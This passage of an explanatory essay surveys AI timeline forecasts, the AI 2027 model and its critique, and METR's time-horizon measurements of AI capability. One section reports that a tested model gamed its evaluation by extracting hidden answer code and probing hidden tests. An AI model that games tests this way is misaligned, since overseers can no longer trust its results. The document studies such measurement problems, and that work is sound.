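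Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, looked at older predictions more systematically, using a collection of 257 predictions about AI. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each date to a single year, taking the midpoint if the forecaster gave a range. Experts' dates were often fifty years apart. When two forecasts differ by that much, at least one must be wrong by 25 years or more.

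Armstrong and Sotala also tested two jokes about AI forecasts. The first is that AI is always about twenty years away, which is soon enough to matter but too far off for a wrong prediction to embarrass the forecaster. This had some support, since 21 of the 62 expert predictions fell 16 to 25 years ahead. The second is that forecasters expect AI just in time to save them from dying. The data did not support this, since only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

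The most quoted finding of Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala's 2012 paper "How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To" was that experts' predictions looked just like those of non-experts, and like 15 earlier predictions that had already failed. In 2016 Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a group that surveys AI researchers, reported that this similarity came from errors in the paper's spreadsheet. The finding should therefore be disregarded, though the wide disagreement among experts doesn't depend on it.

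A long list of failed dates is also weaker evidence than it seems. Until human-level AI appears, every prediction whose date has passed will have failed, whether the technology is a year away or a century away. The failures do discredit the confidence of people such as Simon, who thought they knew all the steps to building it.

Armstrong and Sotala distinguish two routes to AI. If AI needs only "grind", meaning steady work and money, forecasters can extrapolate from past progress. If it needs new insights, nobody knows how to predict when they will come. Their example is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians rarely tried to date. Anyone who extrapolates a trend to superintelligence is assuming that grind is enough, and should say why.

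### Predictions that it would not

Sceptics have also made predictions with deadlines, and some have been right. In 1968 David Levy, a Scottish chess master, bet several AI researchers that no computer would beat him in a match within ten years. He won the bet in 1978, though a computer beat him in 1989. In 1997 the astrophysicist Piet Hut told the *New York Times* that it might be a hundred years, perhaps longer, before a computer beat people at Go, but one did so 19 years later.

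Pinker wrote in 1994 that gardeners, receptionists and cooks would be secure in their jobs for decades. He reasoned that tasks people find easy are hard for AI, and vice versa. His forecast has held for gardeners and cooks for more than thirty years, but receptionists look less safe now that language models can hold a conversation over the telephone. Pinker now admits that he underestimated roughly this ability to converse fluently and usefully.

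Marcus has made more specific claims, which are easier to prove wrong. In 2020 he and the computer scientist Ernest Davis published a list of everyday situations that GPT-3 had misunderstood. In one, a thirsty person pours a little grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice and drinks it, and GPT-3 continued the story by writing that the person was dead. Later models handle such stories easily. Marcus can fairly reply that he was describing the faults of one model, but he also used them to argue that this kind of system didn't understand the world and that making it bigger wouldn't help much. His article *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* appeared in March 2022, a year before GPT-4 came out.

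He then named abilities that AI would lack in 2029, which sceptics seldom do. They included understanding a film, answering questions reliably about a novel, cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, writing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description, and turning any published mathematical proof into a form that a computer can check. The last prediction already looks doubtful, since Claude helped to produce a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis. But that is a single proof, and the prediction was about handling any published proof. No robot can cook in an arbitrary kitchen.

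Some of Marcus's forecasts have held up well. In late 2023 he predicted, mostly correctly, that 2024 would bring many models about as good as GPT-4, a price war and no robust cure for invented facts. His ten tasks with Brundage are also the terms of a bet. If AI can do eight of them by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to charity, and if it can't, Brundage gives $20,000. At those odds, Brundage needs to be at least 91 per cent sure of winning for the bet to make financial sense, although people sometimes bet to start a conversation.

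Larger groups have also underestimated AI progress, as Pinker and Marcus did. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies how well people predict, held a tournament for AI specialists and "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in earlier contests. On four measures of AI progress, the superforecasters gave the actual results an average probability of 9.7 per cent, and the specialists gave them 24.6 per cent. The specialists expected AI to reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, and the superforecasters expected it in 2035. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025. In 2026 the institute said that recent benchmark results suggested its current median expert was still substantially underestimating progress.

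The two groups were mostly predicting different things, so these errors don't cancel out the proponents' errors. People have set dates for human-level AI too early and dates for particular test results too late. Both mistakes can happen at once if a high test score requires much less than the human ability the test was meant to measure.

### Asking researchers

AI Impacts runs the best-known survey of AI researchers. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, report the 2023 edition. The survey has two milestones, AI Impacts explains:

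- **High-level machine intelligence:** unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers.
- **Full automation of labour:** for any occupation, people could build machines that do the work better and more cheaply than human workers.

In 2023 the researchers estimated a 50 per cent chance that machines would be able to do every task by 2047, but they did not give the same chance for every occupation until 2116. These dates are 69 years apart, although the two definitions sound almost the same. An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, and neither definition requires anyone to have adopted the machines.

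Different people answered the two questions, so no one necessarily contradicted themselves. But both groups were drawn from the same population, so the wording of the questions must have changed the answers by decades. One possible explanation is that the questions about occupations first asked people to think about particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver. Imagining a machine that does everything a surgeon does may bring to mind difficulties that the phrase "every task" does not.

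Smaller changes in wording also matter. Some respondents had to name the year by which a milestone would reach a given probability, and others had to give the probability for a given year. The second method tends to produce later dates. The results also depend on how analysts process the answers, as Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* Each respondent supplies only three pairs of years and probabilities, so analysts have to fit a curve through them and then combine all the curves. Suppose three researchers are certain that AI will arrive in 2030, 2045 and 2150 respectively. Analysts can legitimately average either the dates, which gives 2075, or the probabilities, which pass one half in 2045.

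AI Impacts published the newest edition of its survey in September 2026, though it had collected the answers in December 2024. Portfolio's Hungarian report *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) gives the details. The team wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six venues in 2023. It received 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10 per cent, and analysed 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. The date for high-level machine intelligence had moved to 2042 and the date for full automation to 2098, still 56 years apart. The median chance given for human extinction or a similarly severe loss of power had risen from 5 per cent in 2023 to 10 per cent.

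Nine in ten of those invited to take the survey didn't answer, and nobody knows what they think. In 2023 most groups of researchers replied at similar rates, which is mildly reassuring, but people of the same seniority can still differ in how much they care about the subject. Because the leading AI companies now publish less, the survey also probably includes too few of their employees, who know the most about the newest models and have the most money at stake in them.

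The trend across editions is more informative than any single date. The median for high-level machine intelligence was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024. The expected wait fell from 45 years to 18 in eight years. Forecasters who use their information well shouldn't keep revising their dates in one direction, because if they expect to hold an earlier date next year, they should adopt it now. The speed of AI progress seems to have repeatedly surprised researchers as a group. But an 18-year wait also falls inside the 16-to-25-year range that Armstrong and Sotala found so popular.

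### Panels and platforms

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a fixed panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters. It asked them about AGI between 20 April and 11 May 2026. According to its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median panellist gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If most of the panel ever does agree, the experts' median forecast for the year is 2050 and the superforecasters' is 2047.

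The 2050 date is when the probability of AGI reaches one half on the condition that AGI arrives this century. Given a 20 per cent chance that it does not, the overall probability reaches one half only when the conditional probability reaches 62.5 per cent, which must be some years after 2050. The definition of AGI is also demanding, since it requires a system to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every occupation that is mainly non-physical.

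The panel also forecasts its own future opinions. The average expert expected 23 per cent of panellists to say in 2030 that a scenario of rapid progress was the closest match to what had happened. This result first seemed to show that experts gave the scenario a 23 per cent chance, but the institute later corrected its report, and *Introducing LEAP*, a post about the panel, now uses the corrected wording. The difference matters because an expert who was certain that progress would be moderate, but thought that 23 per cent of colleagues would misjudge it, would have given the same answer.

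On Metaculus, a website where anyone can make forecasts, the dates are much earlier. In late July 2026 its users expected "weakly general AI" in August 2028 and the "first general AI system" in October 2032. The first requires a single system to hold a convincing typed conversation (a Turing test), do well on a school mathematics exam, work out what pronouns refer to, and explore the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The second requires a system to pass a longer Turing test, score highly on exams and programming problems, and assemble a model car from its instructions.

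| Forecasters | What AI has to do | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus users, July 2026 | Pass four specific tests, including an old video game | August 2028 |
| Metaculus users, July 2026 | Pass harder tests, including assembling a model car | October 2032 |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | Every task, better and more cheaply than people | 2042 |
| Panel of experts, spring 2026 | Outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical job | 2050, if before 2100 |
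| AI researchers, December 2024 | Every occupation, better and more cheaply than people | 2098 |

These dates can't be read as a consensus, because each row is about a different machine. None is about superintelligence in Bostrom's sense, though the definition that requires a machine to do every task comes close. Metaculus's questions have the clearest rules for deciding the result, but a system could meet the first set and still be unable to do most jobs. The panel's definition is closer to what people care about, but a vote would decide whether it had been met.

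A smaller survey did ask about superintelligence. In October 2026 the publication Cybernews questioned 103 researchers, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), a Romanian report. About 6 per cent, only six people in a sample this small, said that superintelligence already existed, and 21 per cent expected it in six to ten years. The answers about AGI are more useful because they show how much researchers disagree even when they all have the same definition: 22 per cent said it already existed, while 52 per cent thought it needed a fundamental breakthrough. The people best placed to judge are therefore divided over whether AGI depends on grind or insight.

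### How *AI 2027* got its date

*AI 2027* reads as a story, but its writers also published a model of when AI would automate programming. Their milestone was a "superhuman coder", an AI that does the job of a human AI researcher 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheaply. A simple version of the model works like this:

1. It starts from the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate. For a success rate of 80 per cent, the starting value in 2025 was 15 minutes.
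2. Each forecaster chooses the time horizon that a superhuman coder would have. Eli Lifland chose ten years and Nikola Jurkovic a month and a half.
3. The time horizon doubles in 4.5 months. After that, either every doubling takes the same time or each takes 10 per cent less than the last. The forecasters gave each possibility a probability of about 40 per cent.
4. The model then brings the date forward, because AI should speed up the research along the way.

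A computer repeats the calculation many times with randomly drawn inputs to produce a range of dates. The story follows the most likely year, but Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* acknowledges that Kokotajlo's median for an intelligence explosion had already moved to 2028 by publication, and that the story kept 2027 partly because changing it would have been troublesome. Alexander's own dates are later. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, he gives a 25 per cent chance of AGI by 2027 and a 50 per cent chance by 2034, defining AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90 per cent of knowledge-work jobs.

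The most detailed criticism came from a computational physicist who writes under the name titotal. titotal (2025), in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, objects above all to the shrinking doublings. The problem is easiest to see with round numbers. Suppose the first doubling takes 4 months and each later one takes 10 per cent less: 4 months, then 3.6, then 3.24, and so on. The time needed for *n* doublings is

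4 × (1 − 0.9^*n*)/0.1 = 40 × (1 − 0.9^*n*) months

As *n* grows, 0.9^*n* shrinks towards zero and the total approaches 40 months. Infinitely many doublings therefore fit into 40 months. Starting from 15 minutes, and counting 2,000 working hours to the year, the time horizon grows as follows:

| Doublings | Time horizon | Months if each doubling is 10% shorter | Months if every doubling takes 4 months |
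|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8 hours | 16.4 | 20 |
| 10 | 1.5 working months | 26.1 | 40 |
| 20 | 131 working years | 35.1 | 80 |
| 30 | 134,000 working years | 38.3 | 120 |

The forecast date on this curve depends almost entirely on the 10 per cent and the length of the first doubling. The starting and finishing levels hardly matter. If the best model could manage only tasks a million times shorter, about a thousandth of a second long, it would need some 20 extra doublings to reach a month and a half, but these would delay it by only about a year. Lifland's finishing level of ten years is 80 times Jurkovic's month and a half, yet the curve reaches it less than seven months later.

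If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, as the model assumes, the time horizon becomes infinite after 45 months. titotal used the formula to calculate the time horizon in 2030 and got a complex number. A Reddit user reran the full simulation with a starting time horizon of 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes, and the most likely arrival date was still the middle of 2026.

A formula that eventually breaks down can still be a good approximation for a while, as titotal accepts, and the model stops using the curve at the chosen threshold. But the 10 per cent still needs justifying, and titotal found the reasons weak. One was that companies now release models sooner after training them. If so, earlier models were older than their release dates suggest, so recent progress has been slower than it looks. Lifland agreed to drop that argument. Another was that going from one-month to two-month tasks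 takes less new skill than going from one day to two. This may be true of people, but language models learn from examples, and there are far fewer examples of long projects than of short ones.

The past data has only 11 points, and titotal fitted two curves to them about equally well, so the data can't settle which curve is right. By 2030, one predicts an infinite time horizon and the other predicts a time horizon of a few months.

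The critique found other faults:

- **Speeding up twice.** The model applied AI's help with research to every curve, including the supposedly steady one. Run backwards, it implied that progress in 2025 was 66 per cent faster than in 2022 because of AI. Jurkovic's own estimate of the benefit was between 3 and 30 per cent.
- **An unused calculation.** A more elaborate version fitted a curve to scores on a set of research tasks, but the program ignored the result and used dates that the forecasters had typed in. Lifland said that the curve had informed their choices, and promised to make this clear.
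- **A misleading graph.** The writers had shared a graph of the predicted trend that didn't come from the model. Lifland tested it against real runs and agreed that it wasn't representative.

Defenders of the model accepted much of this. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* argues that titotal sometimes demands too close a match with past data. *The practical value of flawed models* calls the critique phenomenal but defends using imperfect models to make decisions. Its writer had already experimented with the simulation and set the probability of the shrinking doublings to about zero. The forecasters said they published the model partly so that others could see and challenge their reasoning. That is a good defence of publishing it, since titotal could find the errors only because the code was public. But it doesn't justify the date, which depended more on the forecasters'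 judgement than the graphs implied.

### How the date has moved

In June 2025 Lifland released a version that treated the 10 per cent as uncertain. A completely new model, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), followed in December. It puts the full automation of programming three to five years later than the old model did, largely because it predicts less help from AI before then.

Newspapers took this as a retreat. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported that the forecast for autonomous programming had moved from 2027 to the early 2030s, with superintelligence in 2034. According to a summary on Longterm Wiki, the forecasters complained that the press had compared their old most likely year with their new median. Kokotajlo's median for AGI had moved much less, from 2028 in early 2025 to about the end of 2029 that August.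 He and his colleagues were right about the statistics, but they should have expected readers to take a scenario named after its most likely year as the forecast.

In February 2026 the forecasters graded their scenario's predictions for 2025 and concluded that measurable progress had run at about 65 per cent of the predicted speed, while most of the less measurable predictions were on schedule. By August they had raised the figure to between 70 and 90 per cent (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*). The scenario was published in April 2025 and has its superhuman coder arriving 23 months later, in March 2027. At 65 per cent of the predicted speed, those 23 months become 35, which moves the date to March 2028. At 90 per cent they become about 26, which moves it to May or June 2027. The forecasters graded their own work, but the results are fairly unfavourable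 to their most likely year, though favourable to the scenario's general picture.

Meanwhile their dates were moving earlier again. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to the middle of 2028. They say a company has one when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. Part of the change came from new measurements, and part came from Kokotajlo reducing the time horizon he thinks an automated coder needs from three years to one, because one new model had impressed him. If time horizons double every four months, that reduction alone moves the date about six months earlier.

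The August update conceded titotal's central worry. Nobody knows what time horizon an automated coder would need, and people still disagree sharply about whether the doublings shrink. The forecasters added two other methods, based on AI companies' revenue and on uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. All three gave similar dates, but the individual forecasters didn't:

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
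|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Three forecasters who worked in the same office and used the same model and data gave median dates that differed by more than two years and upper limits that differed by forty years.

The largest revision came in November. On the 5th, the research group METR estimated that AI progress at Anthropic was running at about twice its historical speed, mostly because of help from AI. Five days later, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher", an AI that a company would dismiss all its human researchers to keep, would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed down. In August Kokotajlo, the boldest of them, had given such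 a system only a 50 per cent chance of arriving before 2029.

The forecasters calculated that progress was 1.7 times as fast as it would have been without AI's help. Even with Kokotajlo's settings, their August model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at less than 4 per cent, so either the model or the calculated speed-up could be wrong. They mainly blamed the model but reached no firm conclusion about what was wrong with it. But METR itself would not have been surprised by any overall speed between 1.3 and 3 times the historical rate, and Anthropic had redacted the most important evidence, as Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) points out.

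They also supported the new date with several simple extrapolations, which put the superhuman researcher between July 2027 and the middle of 2028. Most of these extrapolations start from figures about one company, so their agreement is less impressive than it looks. Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 per cent. He suspects that many people were reacting to things they should have noticed months before. If he is right, the jump in November reflects forecasters' slowness to react as much as developments in AI.

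### What a track record can show

Forecasters are well calibrated if events they give a 70 per cent chance happen about 70 per cent of the time. A weather forecaster can show this within a year, because they make a forecast and see the result every day. Armstrong and Sotala note that experts predict well when they get quick feedback and badly when they get none. Nobody has had feedback on a forecast of superintelligence, and because it would arrive for the first time only once, forecasters cannot build up a record of results as weather forecasters do.

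It is tempting to use the long wait itself as evidence. A rule devised by the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace gives the chance that something will happen in the next *m* years if it has not happened in the last *n*:

*m*/(*n* + *m* + 1)

AI research got its name at a workshop in 1956, so *n* is 70, and the rule gives a 10/81 chance of superintelligence in the next ten years, or about 12 per cent. This is a useful check on people who say 1 per cent or 95 per cent without giving reasons. But the rule treats such a machine as equally likely to be built in 1975 and in 2026, although companies now spend far more on trying to build one. Counting dollars or researchers instead of years would give a higher figure, and nobody knows which is right to count.

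Forecasters can usefully test their skill on nearer events, such as next year's test scores, which the superforecasters of 2022 predicted badly. But success on these may not show that someone can predict superintelligence. A forecaster who extrapolates a trend will predict next year's scores well for as long as the trend lasts, without knowing whether it leads to superintelligence. Someone who predicts every year that superintelligence won't arrive that year will be right every year except the one in which it arrives, even if they know nothing about AI.

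Near-term predictions from the same forecast also tend to succeed or fail together. *AI 2027* made dozens of predictions for 2025, and many missed for the same reason, that progress was slower than it had assumed. Twenty results that share a cause are closer to one large mistake, or one piece of luck, than to twenty separate ones.

Many of the most alarming predictions can't be used to judge a forecaster's accuracy. Mother Jones quotes Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, as seeing "a reasonable chance" of a disaster within six months that kills very large numbers of people. He gives a deadline but no probability, so nobody could use the outcome to judge his calibration. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects estimates with the opposite problem. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, puts the risk of human extinction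 at about 50 per cent, but the statement it cites gives no deadline.

The forecast of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 has a date, a probability above one half and a definition that people could check by asking what an AI company would do without its human researchers. It applies only if nobody deliberately slows down. If companies adopt the pacing that Amodei and the forecasters want, and no such system appears, both the forecasters and their critics will be able to say they were right.

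## What measurements of AI capability show

The forecasters who expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 start from measurements of what AI can already do. AI has improved fast on almost every test devised for it. How much this shows about superintelligence depends on what the tests measure and whether a different analysis of the same data would give similar results.

### How METR measures a time horizon

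Benchmarks tend to become too easy within a year or two. Researchers then write harder ones, and nobody can say how 90 per cent on the old test compares with 40 per cent on the new one. Thomas Kwa and colleagues at METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, found a way round this in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). They put tasks of every difficulty on a single scale, the time that a skilled person needs to complete them. The method, which METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, has five steps:

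1. METR collects tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest more than 20 hours. Each task is self-contained, and a computer can score the result.
2. Paid professionals, with about five years' experience on average, do the tasks as fast as they can. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so 2 hours and 8 hours average to 4. For tasks without a reliable timing, it relies mainly on an expert's estimate.
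3. An AI model attempts each task several times, and every attempt counts as a pass or a fail.
4. A computer fits a curve to the results, which shows how the chance of success falls as the logarithm of the human time rises.
5. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50 per cent.

A technical note by METR (2026) gives the formula for the curve. Slightly rearranged, the chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t* is

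*p* = 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

where *h* is the time horizon and *β* measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half.

Take Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025. On METR's original set of tasks, its curve crossed 50 per cent at 4 hours 49 minutes, or 289 minutes, and 80 per cent at 27 minutes. A success rate of 80 per cent means that (27/289)^*β* is one quarter, which makes *β* about 0.58. A 16-hour task is 3.32 times as long as the time horizon, so the chance of success is

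1/(1 + 3.32^0.58) ≈ 0.33

So a model with a time horizon of nearly five hours would fail one in five tasks that take a person 27 minutes, yet complete a third of those that take two working days. The same formula gives it an 11 per cent chance of completing a task that takes 167 hours, about a working month. METR had no tasks close to that length, so this figure is extrapolated from shorter tasks.

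A time horizon measures the length of tasks by how long they take people, not how long an AI can work alone. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The 50% success rate at the time horizon is an average, and the rate on individual tasks can be very different. When GPT-5 had a time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, METR looked at its results on tasks that take people 90 minutes to 3 hours. It always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Some of those tasks were therefore much harder for GPT-5 than others for reasons besides the time they take people.

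### From a doubling time to a date

Kwa and colleagues (2025) found that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228 and recalculated the doubling time. It was 196 days over the whole period, 131 days for models since 2023, and 89 days for models since 2024.

The date an extrapolation gives depends largely on which of these figures it uses. Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, had a time horizon of about 12 hours. Reaching a working month of 167 hours would take 3.8 more doublings.

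| Doubling time | Where it comes from | Months from 12 to 167 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | Models since 2024, new tasks | 11 |
| 109 days | Models since 2024, old tasks | 14 |
| 131 days | Models since 2023, new tasks | 16 |
| 207 days | Roughly the seven months of the 2025 paper | 26 |

The first two rows cover the same years and differ mainly because METR changed its tasks. The change lowered its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35 and 57 per cent and raised its estimate for GPT-5 by 55 per cent, which made the trend line steeper even though the models were the same. METR thinks the new set of tasks is better but says it probably has a slightly different mix of difficulty.

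There is a reasonable case for either end of the table. The faster pace began at about the time companies started training models to reason at length. The recent trend is the better guide if that kind of training keeps producing gains, but the longer trend is better if the training gave a boost that companies can't repeat.

Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's 228 tasks without METR's assumption that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. He found that tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30 are almost equally hard for AI, while outside that range difficulty rises roughly as METR assumes. Raising an AI's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

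The best models crossed the easy stretch between early 2023, when GPT-4 had a time horizon of about 4 minutes, and December 2024, when OpenAI's o1 reached about 40 minutes. This may explain some of the apparent acceleration in 2024, but it can't explain all of it. Time horizons kept growing above the easy stretch, from one hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 to 12 hours for Opus 4.6 a year later. That is a doubling every 102 days, though the estimate is rough because it uses only two models.

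A model that reached 167 hours would still not be superintelligent. It would complete about half of a set of month-long software tasks, each with a clear goal and a result that a computer can score. According to Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*, people took the 2025 paper as confirmation that AGI would arrive within five years, when its main relevance to AGI was as evidence against the most aggressive forecasts.

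### How firm the numbers are

In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its program, which had penalized large values of *β* and so made every curve shallower than the data justified. For a model that already passes most of the tasks, a shallower curve falls to 50 per cent at a longer task length. Removing the penalty cut the time horizons of recent models by up to 20 per cent.

The same note also reports that Opus 4.6's time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9 when the writer changed its scores so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, even though this is a strictly better performance. The model's occasional failures on easy tasks had made the fitted curve shallow, and removing them let it drop more steeply. Other reasonable choices also lowered the figure. About 15 per cent of the tasks are public, so companies could have trained on them, though Anthropic said it had not. Excluding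 those tasks reduced Opus 4.6's time horizon to 7 hours 11 minutes, and also correcting for errors in the human timings reduced it to 5 hours 20 minutes.

Those errors are large. METR's expanded set has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but it had timed people on only five of them and estimated the rest. When METR checked its estimates against actual timings, 80 per cent were within a factor of four. The longest tasks are probably shorter than they appear, because the most extreme values in noisy data tend to be exaggerated. No task was longer than 30 hours. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, the journalist Lee (2026) points out that the confidence interval for Opus 4.6 therefore ran from 5 hours to 66. He quotes David Rein of METR, who calls the measurement "extremely noisy".

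These errors affect forecasts less than their size suggests. If Opus 4.6's true figure was 5 hours 20 minutes instead of 12 hours, it was 1.2 doublings lower, which delays any later milestone by about three and a half months at one doubling every 89 days. An error in the doubling time affects forecasts more, because it grows with every doubling. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous statistical blogger ErnestScribbler (2026), found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent under every treatment of the human timings it tested, although the time horizons themselves could change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

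METR may have given its hardest tasks to its most skilled people, but this has not been tested. If it did, the human completion times for those tasks are too short, and AI has improved faster than the chart shows. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data to check this.

GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that METR tested in June 2026, raised a problem that no choice of curve could fix. It cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same set-up. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In another it submitted unfinished work designed to reveal the hidden tests. METR (2026) calculated its time horizon in three ways:

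| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest. With a doubling time of 89 days, that gap equals more than a year of progress. METR usually counts cheating as failure, which makes sense for a customer who wants the work done and not a forged result. But a model that cheats on a task might also have been able to do it honestly, in which case counting a failure understates its ability. METR considers none of the three figures robust. It relied on other test scores and the general trend to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

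METR (2026) had already called even the enlarged set of tasks "nearly saturated" in a February progress report, meaning that the best models could do almost all of them. In May it added a warning to its chart that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. A nearly saturated set of tasks can't show whether progress has since sped up or slowed down.

### Whether the tasks resemble real work

In his 2025 critique *The latest AI scaling graph*, Gary Marcus praises the care that went into METR's tasks but objects to the chart's premise that the time people need for a task measures its difficulty. One task, writing a program to match payments across currencies and time zones, took experts an average of 23 hours 37 minutes. METR largely concedes Marcus's point, calling human time "a very imperfect proxy for difficulty-for-models". GPT-5 reliably succeeds at some tasks and reliably fails at others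 of similar length, which also supports it. Human time still works as an average measure over many tasks, since success does fall as human time rises, but it is a poor guide to whether a model will succeed at any particular task.

Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. He cites limitations listed in METR's own paper. A computer must be able to score every task, which rules out work that calls for sensible value judgements. No task involves other agents, and few involve scarce resources or severe consequences for a mistake. He also objects that METR timed a small and unrepresentative group of its peers on the tasks.

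METR accepts most of this in its answers to common questions on its chart page. Agents did worse on the messier tasks in the original study, and much worse when people judged their work as a whole than when automatic tests scored it. METR says that the people in its human sample are skilled professionals, but that they lack the background an employee would bring to each task. A two-hour task is therefore one that a new recruit could do in two hours, and someone who knew the project might need far less time.

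METR has a better answer to the suspicion that the trend is limited to software. *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) looked at other kinds of task, including self-driving and operating a computer through its screen, and found that time horizons grew exponentially at similar rates but differed greatly in length. METR expects time horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. The data for many of these fields were weaker than for software. If the finding is right, AI is improving quickly in many fields but remains far behind in some.

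The technology writer Naam makes the most direct comparison with real work in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using figures that OpenAI and Google published about AI's success on their own researchers' tasks. At an 80 per cent success rate, the time horizon was about nine minutes at Google and, after an adjustment for ambiguous instructions and faulty tools, about 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates that extend METR's chart to current models were 41 and 33 times as high, respectively. Part of the gap arises because METR's testers take longer than experts in a field, who may need as little as a tenth of the time. Even a tenfold difference would leave the estimates three or four times as high.

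Naam adds that OpenAI's 80 per cent figure has grown much more slowly than forecasters predicted. A lower standard of success gives a different impression. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that between March and October its agents' success rate rose from 23 to 46 per cent on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours. Fitting METR's formula to each month's pair of figures, and placing each group of tasks at its geometric midpoint, gives these rough time horizons:

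| Success rate | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

On this estimate, the 50 per cent time horizon doubled about every five months, while the 80 per cent horizon hardly changed. The agents became much better at long tasks without becoming much more reliable on short ones. Two figures a month is little data for fitting a curve, and the 80 per cent horizons are extrapolated to well below the shortest tasks in the data. If the estimate is roughly right, Naam's complaint about reliability is fair, but the agents also improved rapidly at real research work.

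### What a benchmark score means

All these disputes are about construct validity, or whether a test measures what it is meant to. In *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Andrew Bean and colleagues reported a review of 445 language-model benchmarks by 29 experts. About half of the benchmarks were meant to measure something abstract, such as reasoning or harmlessness, but did not define it clearly. Only 16 per cent used statistical tests to compare models, so many reported differences could be due to chance.

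A test score can understate or overstate what a model can do. If a test marks a correct puzzle solution wrong because of its format, it is partly measuring whether the model follows formatting rules. If the questions have been on the internet for years, the test may be measuring memory. A model that answers medical exam questions as well as a doctor can pass the exam, but the exam covers only a small part of what treating patients involves.

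SWE-bench Verified had both kinds of fault. It consists of 500 real problems from open-source software. A model has to write a fix for each problem, and hidden tests check whether the fix works. The set had already been audited once, in 2024, when OpenAI had software developers choose the 500 because many problems in the original SWE-bench were too vague or had unfair tests.

In February 2026 OpenAI published a second one. It examined 138 problems that models often failed, and found that the tests rejected correct solutions to at least 82 of them (59.4 per cent), or 16 per cent of the whole set. A model that fixed every bug properly, but not in the way the tests expected, could score as low as 84 per cent. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training, which raises scores. Nobody can tell from the score alone how far the two errors cancel out. OpenAI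 concluded that the benchmark no longer had much value as a measure of programming ability, and in September Epoch AI rated it "Flawed".

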